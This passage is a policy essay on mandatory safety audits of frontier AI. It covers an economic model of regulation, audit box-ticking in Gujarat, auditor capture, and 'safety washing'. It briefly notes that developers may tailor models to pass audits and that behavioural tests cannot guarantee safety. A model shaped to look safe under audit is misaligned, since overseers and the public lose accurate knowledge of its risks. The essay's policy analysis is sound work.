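In Bova and colleagues' model, society is better off letting companies take risks when the danger is small and the gain in speed is large. In their 2023 illustration, language models carry about a 50% risk of disaster and skipping safety makes companies about four times as fast, so regulation would mostly slow down companies that society would prefer to leave alone.

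The basic model favors less regulation even at a 50% risk of disaster because it counts only the companies' own gains and losses. When Bova and colleagues add harm to the public worth 20% of the benefits of getting the technology early, paying for careful auditors looks considerably better. Few people would apply the basic version to an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Opponents also predict that compulsory audits will turn into box-ticking, as they did for years in Gujarat. Factories bought reports for less than the measurements would have cost, and the regulator only skimmed them. The industry asked the state's High Court to abolish the requirement because the pollution board did not follow up on the reports, but the court refused. The experiment made the same mandate much more useful without changing the penalties for factories, so the failure was largely due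 to how the state had organised the audits.

Audited companies can also capture their auditors. Developers and auditors draw on the same small group of specialists, who may come to share the same blind spots. If being first with a new model is worth billions, a developer could offer a friendly auditor more than any government would pay an honest one. Bova and colleagues reply that many private auditors would be harder to corrupt than a single agency. That is not very convincing for frontier AI, where there may be only a few auditors. Assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work would probably do more to prevent capture.

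The objection that seems hardest to answer is that audits create false confidence. Apollo Research lists this among the limits of audits, along with "safety washing", in which a company uses an audit to look safer than it is. A developer could pass the Illinois audit by keeping weak promises, and many readers would take the result to mean its models were safe. Apollo Research also warns that developers may tailor their models to the audit, and that tests of a model's behaviour cannot guarantee safety.

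Auditors can reduce the danger by changing their tests, keeping them secret and writing plainly about what they did not examine. They can't stop a company from quoting only the favorable parts of an audit report in an advertisement. Under the Illinois act, however, a materially misleading claim about catastrophic risk could lead to a fine. Voluntary reviews can mislead people in the same way, and they give the developer more control over what the reviewer examines.
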